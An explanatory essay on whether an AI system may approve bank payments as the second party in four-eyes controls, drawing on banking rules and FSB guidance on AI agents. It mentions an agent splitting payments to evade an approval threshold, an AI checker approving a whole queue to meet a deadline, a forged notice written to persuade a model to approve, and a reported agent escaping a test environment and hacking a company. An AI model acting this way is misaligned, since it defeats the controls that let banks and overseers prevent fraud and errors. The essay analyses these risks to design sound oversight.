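# Whether an AI system can serve as the checker in bank four-eyes controls

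## The four-eyes control and where AI enters it

A four-eyes control requires a second party, separate from the one who prepared an action, to approve it before it takes effect. Banks use it for payments, changes to stored customer details and many other actions that are hard to undo. They also call it dual control or maker-checker. The maker is the person or system that prepares the action, and the checker is the person or system that approves or rejects it. Traditionally both have been people. AI systems can now read the same documents as a human checker and reach a verdict on them, so a bank could in principle use one as the checker.

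Usage varies somewhat between authorities. The 2024 *Core Principles for effective banking supervision*, an international standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses "four-eyes principle" as a general label for checks and balances, covering segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. *Internal Routine and Controls*, a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for US bank examiners, distinguished joint custody from dual control in its 2004 version, which has since been revised. Joint custody means that two people are equally accountable for guarding something physical, such as a vault with two keys. Dual control means that one person verifies or approves another's work, and this is the sense that matters for AI.

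### One payment from preparation to execution

In an invented but ordinary case, a manufacturing company has borrowed $120 million from a pension fund. Every quarter, the company's bank takes the interest from the company's account and sends it to the fund. Two documents determine the payment. The first is the loan contract, which sets the interest rate at a market reference rate plus a margin of 2 percentage points, or 2.25 points if the company's debt exceeds four times its yearly earnings. Under the contract, the bank calculates interest using the actual number of days in the period and a 360-day year. The second is a notice the fund sends each quarter with the reference rate, the first and last day of the interest period, and the account that should receive the money.

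This quarter the reference rate is 4 percent and the period has 90 days. The maker, an employee in the bank's loan operations department, opens both documents, confirms that the company's debt is below the threshold, and works out the interest:

$120,000,000 × 0.06 × 90/360 = $1,800,000

The maker then enters a payment order with the amount, the currency, the date and the two accounts. The payment system stores the order as pending, and no money moves yet.

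The order now appears in the queue of the checker, a colleague with authority to release payments of this size. The software stops the maker from approving the order from the same login. A careful checker repeats the calculation from the contract and the notice instead of trusting the maker's figures, compares the receiving account with the one the bank has on file, and considers whether the payment is due at all. The checker can approve the order, reject it or return it with a question. If the checker approves it, the system sends the money and records who prepared the order, who approved it and when.

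A mistake caught before approval takes a few minutes to correct, but after approval the bank has to ask other people to give its money back. In August 2020, Citigroup, the agent on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to pay $7.8 million of interest but instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022), some creditors returned the money, but a court at first allowed others to keep it, and Citigroup won on appeal only in September 2022. In the running example, the equivalent mistake would be an order that sends the pension fund its $120 million of principal when only $1.8 million of interest is due.

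Other people are also involved in the payment. Someone negotiated the loan, and someone else will enter the payment in the accounts and compare those accounts with the bank's statements. Segregation of duties means dividing a process so that no single party can carry it through and conceal an error or fraud. The BIS text separates three functions: committing the bank, paying away its funds, and accounting for its assets and liabilities. The FDIC manual gives everyday examples. A loan officer should not pay out the proceeds of a loan, and an employee who can sign checks should not reconcile the bank's accounts at other banks. Segregation of duties concerns the whole process, whereas a four-eyes control applies at one point in it. A bank can therefore have a four-eyes control without segregating duties, for instance if the checker who releases the interest payment also keeps the records that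 would reveal a false one.

### What a checker does that validation and audit do not

Before the order reaches the checker, the payment system validates its format. It tests whether the account number has the right length, the currency code exists, the amount is a number and the payment date is a business day. These tests stop many typing errors, but they cannot establish that the payment is right. An order for $120 million to the pension fund can pass them all, and so can an order for $1.8 million to a thief's account. To find either fault, someone or something must compare the order with the contract, the notice and the bank's records.

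Banks can run both validation and approval through software, which makes the two easy to confuse. The FDIC wrote in 2004 that dual control should work in automated systems as it does in manual ones, and that certain transactions, such as changes to a master file, should require special codes or terminal keys from two people. It judged automated dual control superior to manual dual control, if people use it conscientiously. In that arrangement, the computer enforces the requirement for a second approval, and a person decides whether to give it. An AI checker, meaning a language model or an agent built on one with power to approve or reject, would make that decision itself.

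Some months after the payment, an internal auditor may select it in a sample and examine the documents to see whether the checker did the job. The auditor can no longer stop the payment, but may find that checkers in this department routinely approve orders without opening the contract. Under the BIS principles, internal audit assesses whether the bank's policies and controls are effective and whether staff comply with them. The FDIC manual adds that the internal audit manager should have no responsibility for operating the system of internal control. An auditor who also approved payments would be testing their own approvals. An AI system that reviews last month's payments is not acting as a checker, however good it is at finding errors, because those payments have already been made.

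### The three purposes of the control

The most familiar purpose is to catch mistakes. The FDIC manual says a second participant causes the work of one "to serve as proof for the accuracy of another". The maker in the running example might overlook the clause that raises the margin and prepare an order for $1,800,000 when the company owes $1,875,000. The smaller figure looks plausible, so a checker finds the error only by reading the clause and looking up the company's debt. The second calculation is therefore useful as proof only if it does not simply copy the first. Both the FDIC and the *Internal Control* booklet of the Comptroller's Handbook, which guides examiners of US national banks, set the aim of internal control at "reasonable assurance" rather than perfection.

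The control also deters fraud. A maker who wants to divert the $1.8 million can enter a different account number, but must then deceive or recruit the checker, who can release orders but cannot create them. Much of the deterrence comes before any check takes place, because a would-be thief expects a colleague to look. For similar reasons, the FDIC manual recommends that officers and employees stay away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks a year, since a large embezzlement usually requires the embezzler to be constantly present to manipulate records and fend off inquiries. It warns that the benefit may largely disappear if nobody else takes over the absent person's work. Both controls depend on a second party who has no part in the scheme and who handles the actual work.

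Finally, the control fixes responsibility, a phrase taken from the FDIC manual's advice on tellers' cash. The advice is to give each teller funds that nobody else can access, because when cash is missing from a shared till the bank cannot tell who was responsible, which is unfair to everyone concerned. The same reasoning applies to approvals. If the interest goes to the wrong account, the record of maker and checker shows the bank whom to ask for an explanation. The explanation may lead to retraining or dismissal, or it may clear someone who followed procedure but was deceived by a forged notice.

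A competent colleague usually serves all of these purposes at once, which may be why people seldom separate them. But a check can serve one purpose and fail another. Two employees who share a login may catch each other's mistakes very well but leave no record of who approved what. A junior checker who dares not refuse a superior's order leaves a clear signature but deters nobody. The distinction is hard to ignore with an AI checker, because software that repeats an interest calculation flawlessly is still not someone a bank can hold accountable.

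### Language models, foundation models and agents

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. This training enables it to summarise a contract, answer questions about it and carry out calculations. It relies on learned patterns rather than rules a programmer wrote for the case, so it can handle a clause in unfamiliar wording where ordinary payment software would fail. But it can also misread the clause and give a wrong answer in confident language.

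A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which many products and agents are built. Few organisations train such models, so a bank that buys a payment assistant from one vendor and a checking tool from another may not notice that both run on the same foundation model.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools. An employee could use a language model alone to work out that the interest comes to $1.8 million. An agent could also open the contract in the document store, look up the receiving account, and fill in and submit the payment order. If the bank gives it the necessary permissions, it could also press the approval button.

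The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, wrote in June 2026 that financial institutions are rapidly adopting AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that major banks increasingly use agents in fraud detection and payment workflows. First Internet Bank of Indiana also uses agents in compliance reviews for loans under the US Small Business Administration's programmes. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that a review which took eight to ten hours now takes less than one. Such time savings explain the interest in automating checks, but they do not determine whose approval counts, because an agent can do nearly all the work of a review and still leave the decision to a person.

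### Four arrangements

An AI system can enter the control in the maker's place, in the checker's place, in both, or beside a human checker.

With a human maker and an AI checker, the loan operations employee prepares the $1.8 million order as before. The AI checker reads the contract and the notice, repeats the calculation, compares the receiving account with the bank's records and releases the payment. The maker is then the only person who has seen it. This may work well for catching honest mistakes. But a dishonest maker no longer has a colleague reviewing the order, and over many payments could learn which orders the software approves.

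With an AI maker and a human checker, an agent reads the two documents and fills in the order, and an employee approves it. A person still gives the required approval, so the control is formally intact. But instead of checking a colleague's work, the employee now checks the work of a machine that is nearly always right. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that staff in this position stop noticing the machine's mistakes.

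With an AI maker and an AI checker, one agent prepares the order, another releases it, and no person looks at this payment before the money leaves. People chose the models, wrote their instructions and perhaps set a limit on the amount, but those decisions apply to payments in general. It is also less clear that the bank has two separate parties. If both agents run on the same foundation model, they may misread the margin clause in the same way. Even two quite different models may accept a forged notice with a thief's account number if neither has anything else to compare it with.

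In the remaining arrangement, an AI check precedes a human approval. A person or an agent prepares the order, and an AI system examines it and attaches its findings, for example that the amount matches the contract but the receiving account differs from last quarter's. A human checker then decides. The bank may also let the AI system stop an order, so long as only a person can release one. Because no order is released without a person's approval, the control does not depend on whether an AI approval counts. The human approval adds a further examination of the payment if the checker opens the contract and the notice, but little more than a signature if the checker reads only the findings.

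The dispute therefore concerns only the two arrangements in which an AI checker releases the payment, not whether banks should use AI in checking at all. Suppose the bank may not send the $1.8 million until a second party has approved it, and an AI checker approves it. No person other than the maker has examined the payment, and the maker may not be a person either. The question is whether the AI's approval may count as the one the control requires.

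## Whether the rules require the second reviewer to be a person

The simplest argument against an AI checker is that the wording of the rules requires a second person and software is not a person, so the bank is one person short if an AI system releases the $1.8 million interest payment. The point about software is hardly in dispute, since no major legal system treats a language model as a person. But the argument also assumes that some rule binding the bank requires a second person for this payment, and that the AI's approval does not count as the approval of whoever put it in that role. Those assumptions need more care.

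### The wording on who performs the check

Much of the international wording comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets standards for bank regulation. The Committee wrote the Core Principles, which the BIS publishes, and describes dual control in more detail in *Operational risk* (2026), a chapter of its draft consolidated guidelines. A 1998 Basel framework on internal control reappears in a document on the Reserve Bank of India's website. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Article 6* (2018) puts similar guidance into a national standard. In the United States, the FDIC manual and the Comptroller's Handbook set out what examiners should look for. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, sets out its expectations in the MaRisk circular, quoted here in its 2024 version.

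| Text | Wording | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Principles, BIS, 2024 | "segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets, double signatures" | Nobody named | International standard |
| Operational risk chapter, Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2026 draft | "two or more separate entities (usually persons)" | Entities | Guideline |
| 1998 Basel framework, as repeated by the Reserve Bank of India | "personnel are not assigned conflicting responsibilities" | Personnel | Guideline in the Basel original |
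| Article 6, Central Bank of the UAE, 2018 | "appropriate segregation of duties and dual control" | Nobody named | Mandatory ("must") |
| Internal Control booklet, Comptroller's Handbook, 2001 | "the same employee" should not originate, process and reconcile a transaction | Employees | Guidance for examiners |
| FDIC manual, 2004 version | One person verifies or approves another's work | Persons | Guidance for examiners |
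| MaRisk, 2024 version | "different employees" perform incompatible activities | Employees | BaFin's interpretation of banking law |

The Basel chapter on operational risk is the most favourable to an AI checker. "Entities" is broader than "persons", and "usually" allows exceptions, so read literally, one of the two entities could be a software agent. But that reading relies heavily on the wording of a parenthesis. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), the consultation paper for the draft, explains that the new chapters compile existing guidance and add no new expectations. The operational risk chapter draws on principles from March 2021, before banks had language-model agents that could approve a payment.

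The phrase also closely matches a long-standing definition in data security. The payment card industry, for example, uses that definition for arrangements that stop any one person from obtaining a complete cryptographic key. The two entities act "in concert", a phrase the Basel text also uses, like two employees who each hold one key to a vault. This is closer to joint custody than to a checker examining a maker's work. The Basel wording does not exclude software, but it is weak evidence that the Committee meant to accept software as an approver.

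The Core Principles list controls without naming who performs them, but a neighbouring criterion requires supervisors to determine that the staff of the back office and control functions have enough expertise and authority to be "an effective check and balance" on the units that originate business. A bank that replaced all of its checkers with software would have difficulty meeting that criterion. It might well meet it if it kept a capable operations department and let software release routine interest payments, because the criterion concerns the strength of the department and does not require one of its members to approve each payment.

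The 2001 booklet from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, mostly assumes that the checkers are people. It says that bank personnel should independently test the information employees enter into processing systems, and that an appropriate level of management should authorise all transactions over a specified limit, with dual signatures. It is hard to read "level of management" as including a language model. Yet the booklet also lists "computer-programmed controls" as an example of independent checks, alongside account reconciliation and management review. It also says that human beings "still must execute most control systems". That remark is a warning about tired and distracted staff, but the word "most" implies that even in 2001 some control systems did not need people to execute them.

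Like the US manuals, ordinary usage in banking suggests that the second reviewer is a person. BankersOnline's *Defining Internal Controls* (2006), an answer to a banker's question, uses the word "individuals" in explaining both dual control and segregation of duties. A bank's operations manager in 2006 would probably have found it odd to be asked whether the second individual could be a computer program.

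### Rules that forbid a combination of duties

Several of these texts prohibit one person from holding two incompatible jobs but do not require a second person. The difference matters when software takes over one of the jobs.

The 1998 Basel wording, under which a bank must not assign conflicting responsibilities to personnel, leads to an absurd result if read literally. An employee could prepare an interest payment and an AI checker could release it, because no member of the bank's personnel would have both responsibilities. But a single AI agent could also prepare the payment, approve it and record it in the accounts, since no employee would then have any responsibilities to conflict. Segregation of duties exists to prevent exactly this. The rule uses the word "personnel" because in 1998 personnel were the parties who could combine the jobs.

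A sensible reader therefore has to extend "personnel" to cover software that does the work of personnel. This weakens the argument from wording, because anyone who opposes an AI checker then needs a reason why software counts as a party when the rule forbids concentration of duties but not when it calls for separation. There may be a good reason, such as that the bank cannot discipline an AI agent after it sends money to a thief, so software might be able to create the danger without being able to provide the remedy. However, that reason comes from the purpose of the control rather than the word "personnel".

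MaRisk's requirement that "different employees" perform the two activities falls somewhere between prohibiting one employee from doing both and demanding two employees. If an employee is the maker and an AI is the checker, no employee does both, but only one employee is involved. For lending decisions, the circular instead requires two approving votes, one from the front office and one from the back office, though a bank may use a single vote for types or sizes of loan that it has classed as less risky. Each vote belongs to a department, which sounds more open to automation, but BaFin surely expected an employee to cast it when it wrote the circular.

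The FDIC's definition of dual control and the OCC's advice on large transactions both describe a positive act by a second human being, so an AI approval does not fit either description. Whether they prevent a bank from using an AI checker depends on how binding they are.

### How far the texts bind a bank

The Basel Committee cannot give banks orders. According to its consultation paper, its decisions have "no legal force", and jurisdictions bring its guidelines into their own frameworks in various ways. Committee members have agreed to implement the standards fully for internationally active banks, and outside assessors use the Core Principles, which apply to all banks, to review a country's supervision. Guidelines such as the operational risk chapter get neither kind of review. A November 2026 notice from the Bank of Japan reports that the Committee has finalised the consolidated guidelines,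 but this does not make them law.

National authorities can make internal control standards binding. The Basel guideline says banks "should" design internal controls to give reasonable assurance that operations are effective, assets are safe and reports are reliable. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Control and Mitigation* (2012) sets nearly the same aims but uses the word "must". The UAE standard makes dual control itself compulsory, though the word "appropriate" leaves room for judgement about where it is needed. The sentence imposing this duty does not specify who or what must perform the control, so a bank in the UAE that wanted to use an AI checker would need its supervisor's view of what "dual control" means.

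In the United States, the clearest references to people appear in documents that are not law. The OCC (2001) wrote the Internal Control booklet for its supervision of national banks and generally applies it to the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks too. The booklet is old, but the OCC still listed it on its website in November 2026. The underlying rules are the safety and soundness standards in Part 30 of the federal banking regulations. The Comptroller's Handbook summarises them without mentioning a second person: a bank should have controls suited to its size and risks, with clear lines of authority and responsibility and adequate procedures to safeguard its assets.

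The OCC can enforce those general standards. If a bank falls short, the OCC may require a plan to correct the deficiency, and if the bank fails to submit a satisfactory plan, the OCC must order the correction. An examiner who disliked an AI checker could use this power, but would most likely have to argue that the bank's controls were inadequate for its risks, not just that only one human had handled the payment. The argument from wording therefore has the least support in the rules with the most legal force, at least in these US texts.

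### The other four-eyes principle in EU law

Supervisors and lawyers also commonly use the term "four-eyes principle" for a different requirement in EU banking law. Under the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, authorities may license a bank only if at least two persons effectively direct its business. This requirement is meant to prevent a dominant executive from running a bank alone.

A bank can meet either requirement without meeting the other. It fails the licensing condition if a single chief executive directs its business alone, even if two employees examine every payment. Two capable directors are enough to meet the condition even if one clerk releases payments unchecked, although the bank's supervisor would object to that on other grounds. The directive also expects a bank's leaders to be of good repute and to have sufficient knowledge, skills and experience, so a language model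 could not plausibly be one of the two. But this provision covers who runs the bank, so it does not rule out an AI checker for interest payments.

### How legislators write when they mean humans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a four-eyes rule that requires the reviewers to be people. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage against a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article allows an exception in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

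"Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company or other body that the law also treats as a person. The term clearly excludes an AI agent, whereas "entity" or "personnel" would leave room for doubt. The article also requires the two people to verify the match separately, so the second cannot merely countersign the first one's conclusion. It is cited here only as an example of drafting, since it does not apply to the interest payment or even to the ordinary face check with which a banking app confirms a customer's identity.

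None of the banking texts in the table uses the term "natural person", but in the older texts this is weak evidence that software was acceptable. The FDIC had no reason to use the term in 2004, because no machine could then read a loan contract and reach a verdict on it, whereas the EU legislators wrote with such machines in mind. The contrast would mean more if a banking authority had recently rewritten its dual control rule with AI agents in mind and had still left out the word "natural". The Basel Committee's 2026 draft doesn't meet that condition, because the Committee deliberately left existing policies unchanged and warned that some chapters might not match its members' current views.

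### Payments that software already releases

The strongest objection to a strict requirement of a second person is that banks routinely send payments that no employee has reviewed. When a customer sends $200 from a phone, the bank's software confirms the login, the balance and the daily limit, screens the names against sanctions lists, and sends the money. No employee prepares or approves the payment. Bankers call this straight-through processing, and it handles more payments than any staff could examine. If the rules required a second person for every payment, banks would be breaking them constantly, and their supervisors would know.

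The objection refutes the claim that every payment needs two people, but its implications for AI checkers are less clear, because a bank can omit the second person for two different reasons. It may have decided that a type of payment does not need a four-eyes control. The OCC's example of dual signatures above a specified limit implies that transactions below the limit can go without them. Or the bank may treat the software's tests as a check, as the OCC did when it counted computer-programmed controls among independent checks. The Basel guidelines also describe automated processes as less prone to error than manual ones, provided the bank governs the technology soundly. The $200 payment is mainly an example of a payment outside the four-eyes control, so it is poor evidence that software can serve as the second party within that control.

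The US Securities Exchange Act provides a better legal basis for automatic release. The Comptroller's Handbook explains that banks with registered securities need accounting controls under which transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A specific authorisation covers one transaction, such as a manager's signature on the $1.8 million order. A general authorisation covers a class of transactions in advance. On this view, software that releases a payment carries out a decision the manager has already made.

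Suppose the bank lets its payment system release an interest payment under four conditions. The amount must equal the figure in the loan system, the receiving account must match the one on file, the date must be the contractual due date, and the amount must not exceed $2 million. The order for $1.8 million passes, while the mistaken order for $120 million and an order to a thief's account both fail. The manager who approved the conditions can work out the result for any order by hand, and if the result is bad, the fault lies in the conditions or in the data the system compared.

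Suppose the manager instead instructs a language model to release the payment if the payment matches the contract and the notice. Whether the margin is 2 or 2.25 percentage points then depends on how the model interprets the clause and the company's accounts. The manager has chosen the model but has not decided which margin applies. The vendor may later replace the model with a version that interprets the clause differently. A forger could also add a sentence to the notice to persuade the model to approve the payment, which would not affect a program that only compares two account numbers.

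These differences weaken the precedent but do not invalidate it. A manager who allows an experienced clerk to release payments up to $2 million has given a general authorisation, even though the manager cannot predict how the clerk will read every contract either. Banks also let statistical fraud models clear card payments within moments. These models learn their criteria from past transactions, so no manager has written the criteria down or could easily state them. A general authorisation can evidently cover decisions that involve some judgement, and the phrase itself does not limit it to fixed rules.

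But authorising the release of a payment does not create a second party. If a bank authorises a clerk to both prepare and release interest payments, the release is authorised but there is still no four-eyes control. The same holds if an AI checker operates under management's general authorisation. Management's decision to authorise the checker does not check whether the employee who prepared a particular order used the wrong margin. Any second check on that order comes from the model, and the precedent of straight-through processing does not settle the original question of whether the model's check should count.

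The precedent does support a more modest course. The Basel guideline warns against conflicting duties without dual controls "or other countermeasures", so dual control is one of several acceptable remedies. A bank could decide that interest payments below $2 million no longer need two people, and rely instead on an AI check, a fixed limit and later reconciliation. It would have to defend these countermeasures to its supervisor as adequate for the risk. Somebody would then have decided which payments may go out on one person's work and accepted the risk. If the bank instead kept a rule requiring two people and counted the AI as one of them, its records would show two approvals and might hide the fact that anyone had made such a decision.

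The bank's own procedures may be the strictest rules that apply. The Comptroller's Handbook includes compliance with internal policies and procedures among the objectives of internal control, and it alerts examiners to practices that have come to differ from them, for example because employees take shortcuts or nobody updated the instructions after a reorganisation. If the loan operations manual requires a second employee to release the interest payment, an AI release breaches the manual, even if one reads the Basel Committee's "usually" as allowing it. The bank would have to change the manual first. Its board and senior management would answer for the change, since under the OCC's guidance they cannot delegate their responsibility for internal control.

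## What financial supervisors have said about AI checking AI

Most of the wording on dual control predates AI agents that can approve payments. Financial supervisors have since begun to write about agents directly. They are fairly open to using AI to monitor other AI, because people cannot watch everything a large number of agents do. They have said much less about letting one AI system approve what another has prepared. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) came closest in June 2026, when it proposed human approval "or dual authorisation" for large transactions by agents, but it did not state whether an AI could be one of the two authorisers.

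### Monitoring and approval

The same model reading the same documents can either monitor payments or approve them, but the two roles affect a payment differently. Suppose an AI agent prepares the $1.8 million interest payment and a second AI system monitors the agent. The second system raises an alert if something looks wrong, and otherwise the payment goes ahead. If that system crashes overnight, payments continue unmonitored. If the second system is instead a checker, the payment stays pending until the checker approves it, so a crash delays the interest but does not let a fraudulent payment through.

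Monitoring and approval also tend to find different faults. In *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the consultation report that contains its June draft, the FSB suggests monitoring which tools and databases an agent uses, since an agent that opens more customer records than its task requires may be exceeding its role. A checker who compares the finished order with the contract and the notice would not notice this. But monitoring tool use would not catch an agent that opens the right documents and then applies a margin of 2 percentage points when the contract requires 2.25.

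A supervisor can therefore support AI monitoring without accepting AI approval, and the FSB's draft needs reading with that in mind.

### The FSB's case for AI monitoring

The FSB published the draft on 10 June 2026 and invited comments until 22 July. It contains 12 sound practices, which the FSB describes as a menu for financial institutions, not an international standard. The practices are not binding, and a bank that follows them must still meet its local legal and regulatory requirements, including any national rule that requires a second person to approve a payment.

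Under the tenth practice, institutions should have human oversight suited to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI. The FSB lists six common forms of oversight, which a bank can combine. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the interest payment.

| Form of oversight | How it works | Example with the interest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision the AI makes | An employee approves each order before the money leaves |
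| AI-in-the-loop | AI helps people monitor, and people stay in control | Software flags an unfamiliar account and an employee responds |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person intervenes periodically or when necessary | An agent releases routine orders and refers doubtful ones to an employee |
| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | A manager allows the agent to release orders up to $2 million |
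| Kill switch | People can halt or restrict the AI | An employee stops all releases after two wrong payments |
| Contestability | People can appeal against the AI's output | The pension fund disputes the amount of interest |

The FSB uses "AI-in-the-loop" to describe an arrangement in which an AI produces alerts and people decide what to do about them. The AI does not take over the approver's job, as the similarity to "human-in-the-loop" might suggest. The FSB expects this arrangement to become more useful as institutions give more tasks to AI. It resembles having an AI check a payment before a human approves it, except that the monitoring may take place after the payment.

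An AI checker fits better under "human-on-the-loop". The AI would release most payments itself and refer the rest to an employee, for example when its confidence is low. The FSB accepts that some AI systems will act without a person approving each decision. But referrals based on confidence catch the AI's errors only if its confidence is low when it is wrong. It may misread the margin clause with high confidence, and a well-made forged notice contains nothing that would lower its confidence.

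The FSB accepts AI monitoring mainly because of scale. The Asian Banker reports that the draft describes agents that take hundreds of steps towards a goal and can go wrong at any of them. Real-time human monitoring becomes less practical as banks use more agents, so a bank may sometimes need another AI agent to help monitor the steps. The FSB goes a little further in its advice on agents, accepting that monitoring may in some cases have to be continuous or "performed by AI". It adds that financial institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the active monitoring.

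This argument is weaker for approval, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank's agents prepare 200 loan payments a day and take 300 steps on each, such as opening a document or looking up an account. Checking all 60,000 steps at ten seconds each would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working full time. But a checker does not have to follow every step. Examining the 200 finished orders for ten minutes each would take about 33 hours, or four or five people. The bank may still want to save their salaries, but it can't claim that human approval is impossible. The argument from scale would be much stronger for 200,000 small payments a day, though banks do not usually apply a four-eyes control to those.

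People can also approve the rules for screening payments instead of each payment. In an FSB case study described by The Asian Banker, a bank's agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and the bank's fraud analysts must review and accept each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or revise three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and it helped cut fraud losses by over 20 percent in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. The agent is the maker and the analysts are the checkers, but software then applies the approved rules to a great many payments that no employee reads.

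A loan operations department could copy this approach. An agent might propose conditions for releasing interest payments, employees would approve them, and ordinary software would apply them. The amount of approval work would then stay the same however many payments there are. But this only works for rules whose results the team can predict, such as requiring two account numbers to match, and not for an open instruction to a language model.

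### Human approval or dual authorisation

The part of the draft closest to the four-eyes control deals with agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money. The controls the FSB lists include "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value". A bank might also deny agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment, and it would keep an audit trail of what the agents did.

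The word "or" makes the first of these controls hard to interpret. Suppose the threshold is $1 million and an agent has prepared the order for $1.8 million. Human approval presumably means that one employee approves it. Dual authorisation might mean that two employees approve it, as a stricter alternative for particularly large payments. It might also mean that the agent and an employee each authorise it, though this would hardly differ from human approval. The reading most favourable to an AI checker is that the agent and a second agent each authorise it, with no person involved.

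The FSB's June draft does not rule out a second AI agent giving the second authorisation, since its section on human oversight never states who or what may authorise. But the context counts against that reading. Dual authorisation appears in a list about human oversight, and a neighbouring item suggests requiring human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original scope. It would be strange to require a person for high-risk actions in general and then let a bank avoid that requirement for its largest payments by adding a second agent. Reuters summarised the draft as asking for human approval of high-risk actions such as transactions above certain thresholds, and did not mention dual authorisation. This summary suggests how a reader without a stake in the matter would understand the text, though it has no authority over what the FSB meant.

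The favourable reading has a further difficulty, because an AI checker with the power to release payments is itself an agent that executes financial transactions. If the bank requires human approval when an agent sends $1.8 million, it is unclear why it should drop that requirement when a different agent filled in the order. Having a third agent approve the second one's release would raise the same problem. If the bank replied that the AI checker only gives a verdict and the payment system executes the transaction, the same reasoning would cover the AI maker, which only fills in a form, and no agent would ever count as executing a transaction.

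This difficulty also arises when a human is the maker and an AI is the checker, an arrangement the FSB does not discuss. The bank could argue that a person was involved because an employee prepared the order. But if that preparation counts as the human approval, the employee has approved their own work, which a four-eyes control is supposed to prevent.

The draft calls for neither human approval nor dual authorisation for payments below the threshold. A bank could add an AI checker for these payments as an extra precaution without replacing anyone.

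The FSB also recommends giving each agent its own documented identifier and only the permissions it needs for its task, which would help a bank separate two agents properly. The maker could then create orders but not release them, and the checker could release orders but not create or change them. The payment system can enforce this division just as it prevents an employee from approving an order created under the same login.

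However, one party can control two separate identities. In its advice on cyber risk, the FSB's draft mentions a scenario from the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a British forum of public authorities and private firms. In the scenario, a criminal uses AI to get past a financial institution's internal controls and create staff accounts, then uses them for data theft, fraud and unauthorised transactions. The scenario applies equally to dual authorisation, because a criminal with two such accounts could prepare a payment from one and approve it from the other, and the payment system would record a maker and a checker. Two logins therefore do not show that two independent parties examined a payment, whether the logins belong to supposed employees or to AI agents.

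### What changed in October 2026

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents in response to comments on the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls involved. It called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and recommended that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

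The Express Tribune's story does not mention dual authorisation, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the omission is not evidence that the FSB removed the phrase, or that it kept the phrase and explained who may authorise. The changes it does report point towards more human approval for risky payments, and a bank would be unwise to treat the ambiguous June wording as permission to use an AI checker.

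A trigger based on risk can work better than one based only on value. A $50,000 payment to an account whose details were changed yesterday is probably more dangerous than a $1.8 million payment to an account that has received the same company's interest for three years. A value threshold also creates a reason to split payments. An agent instructed to pay on time might learn that two $900,000 orders go out immediately while one $1.8 million order waits for an employee, and start splitting payments even if nobody told it to avoid the control. A trigger that adds up all payments to the same recipient on the same day would catch this.

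The bank also has to decide what will determine whether a trigger has been met. Ordinary software can check whether the receiving account changed in the past month or whether the day's total exceeds $1 million. Other triggers need judgement, such as one that calls for an employee whenever the contract is ambiguous. If the agent makes that judgement itself, it will often see no need to ask an employee when it has misread the margin clause. A second AI system could decide instead, and this might be a good use for it. But if the second system wrongly decides that no employee is needed, the payment goes out without human approval, so the bank should still have some triggers that do not depend on either model's judgement.

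The agent must also be unable to bypass such triggers. The Express Tribune links policymakers' concern to a series of incidents in which AI systems appeared able to get round safeguards, including one in July 2026 when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Telling an agent in its prompt to ask for approval above $1 million is weak protection if it behaves this way. A payment system that blocks the order until an employee enters their credentials is much stronger protection, provided the agent cannot obtain those credentials.

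The other reported change concerns the FSB's suggestion in June that institutions with growing numbers of agents adapt their human resources controls to treat them as "synthetic employees". A bank might, for example, give every agent a supervisor and a written role, and withdraw its access when the role ends. The FSB did not propose that agents count as employees for purposes other than managing them. But a bank could easily have extended the analogy to rules such as the German requirement that "different employees" perform incompatible activities, by counting an agent that prepared payments and an agent that approved them as two different employees.

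The FSB removed the suggestion from the final guidance and, The Express Tribune reports, replaced it with a warning that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change removes an argument for AI checkers but does not prohibit them. A checker that reasons differently from people might even notice mistakes that a colleague of the maker would repeat. But the warning is a reason to doubt that a control designed for employees will work unchanged for agents. For example, a clerk told to clear the approval queue by five o'clock understands that wrong payments should still not go out, while an AI checker given the same instruction might approve everything in the queue.

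### Accountability without a person at every step

A person can give a required approval without examining anything. In its draft, the FSB defined effective oversight as oversight by people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, as opposed to box-ticking. It suggested rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions, assigning the monitoring of a deployed system to people who did not design it, and investigating cases in which staff approve every recommendation an agent makes. An employee whose bonus depends on the number of payments released per hour may be able to find the wrong margin and have the authority to reject the order, but has little incentive to open the contract.

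Some officials doubt that AI governance should center on having a person approve each decision. The Bank of England discussed this human-in-the-loop approach at roundtables in early 2026. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that Bank of England and FSB executives had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

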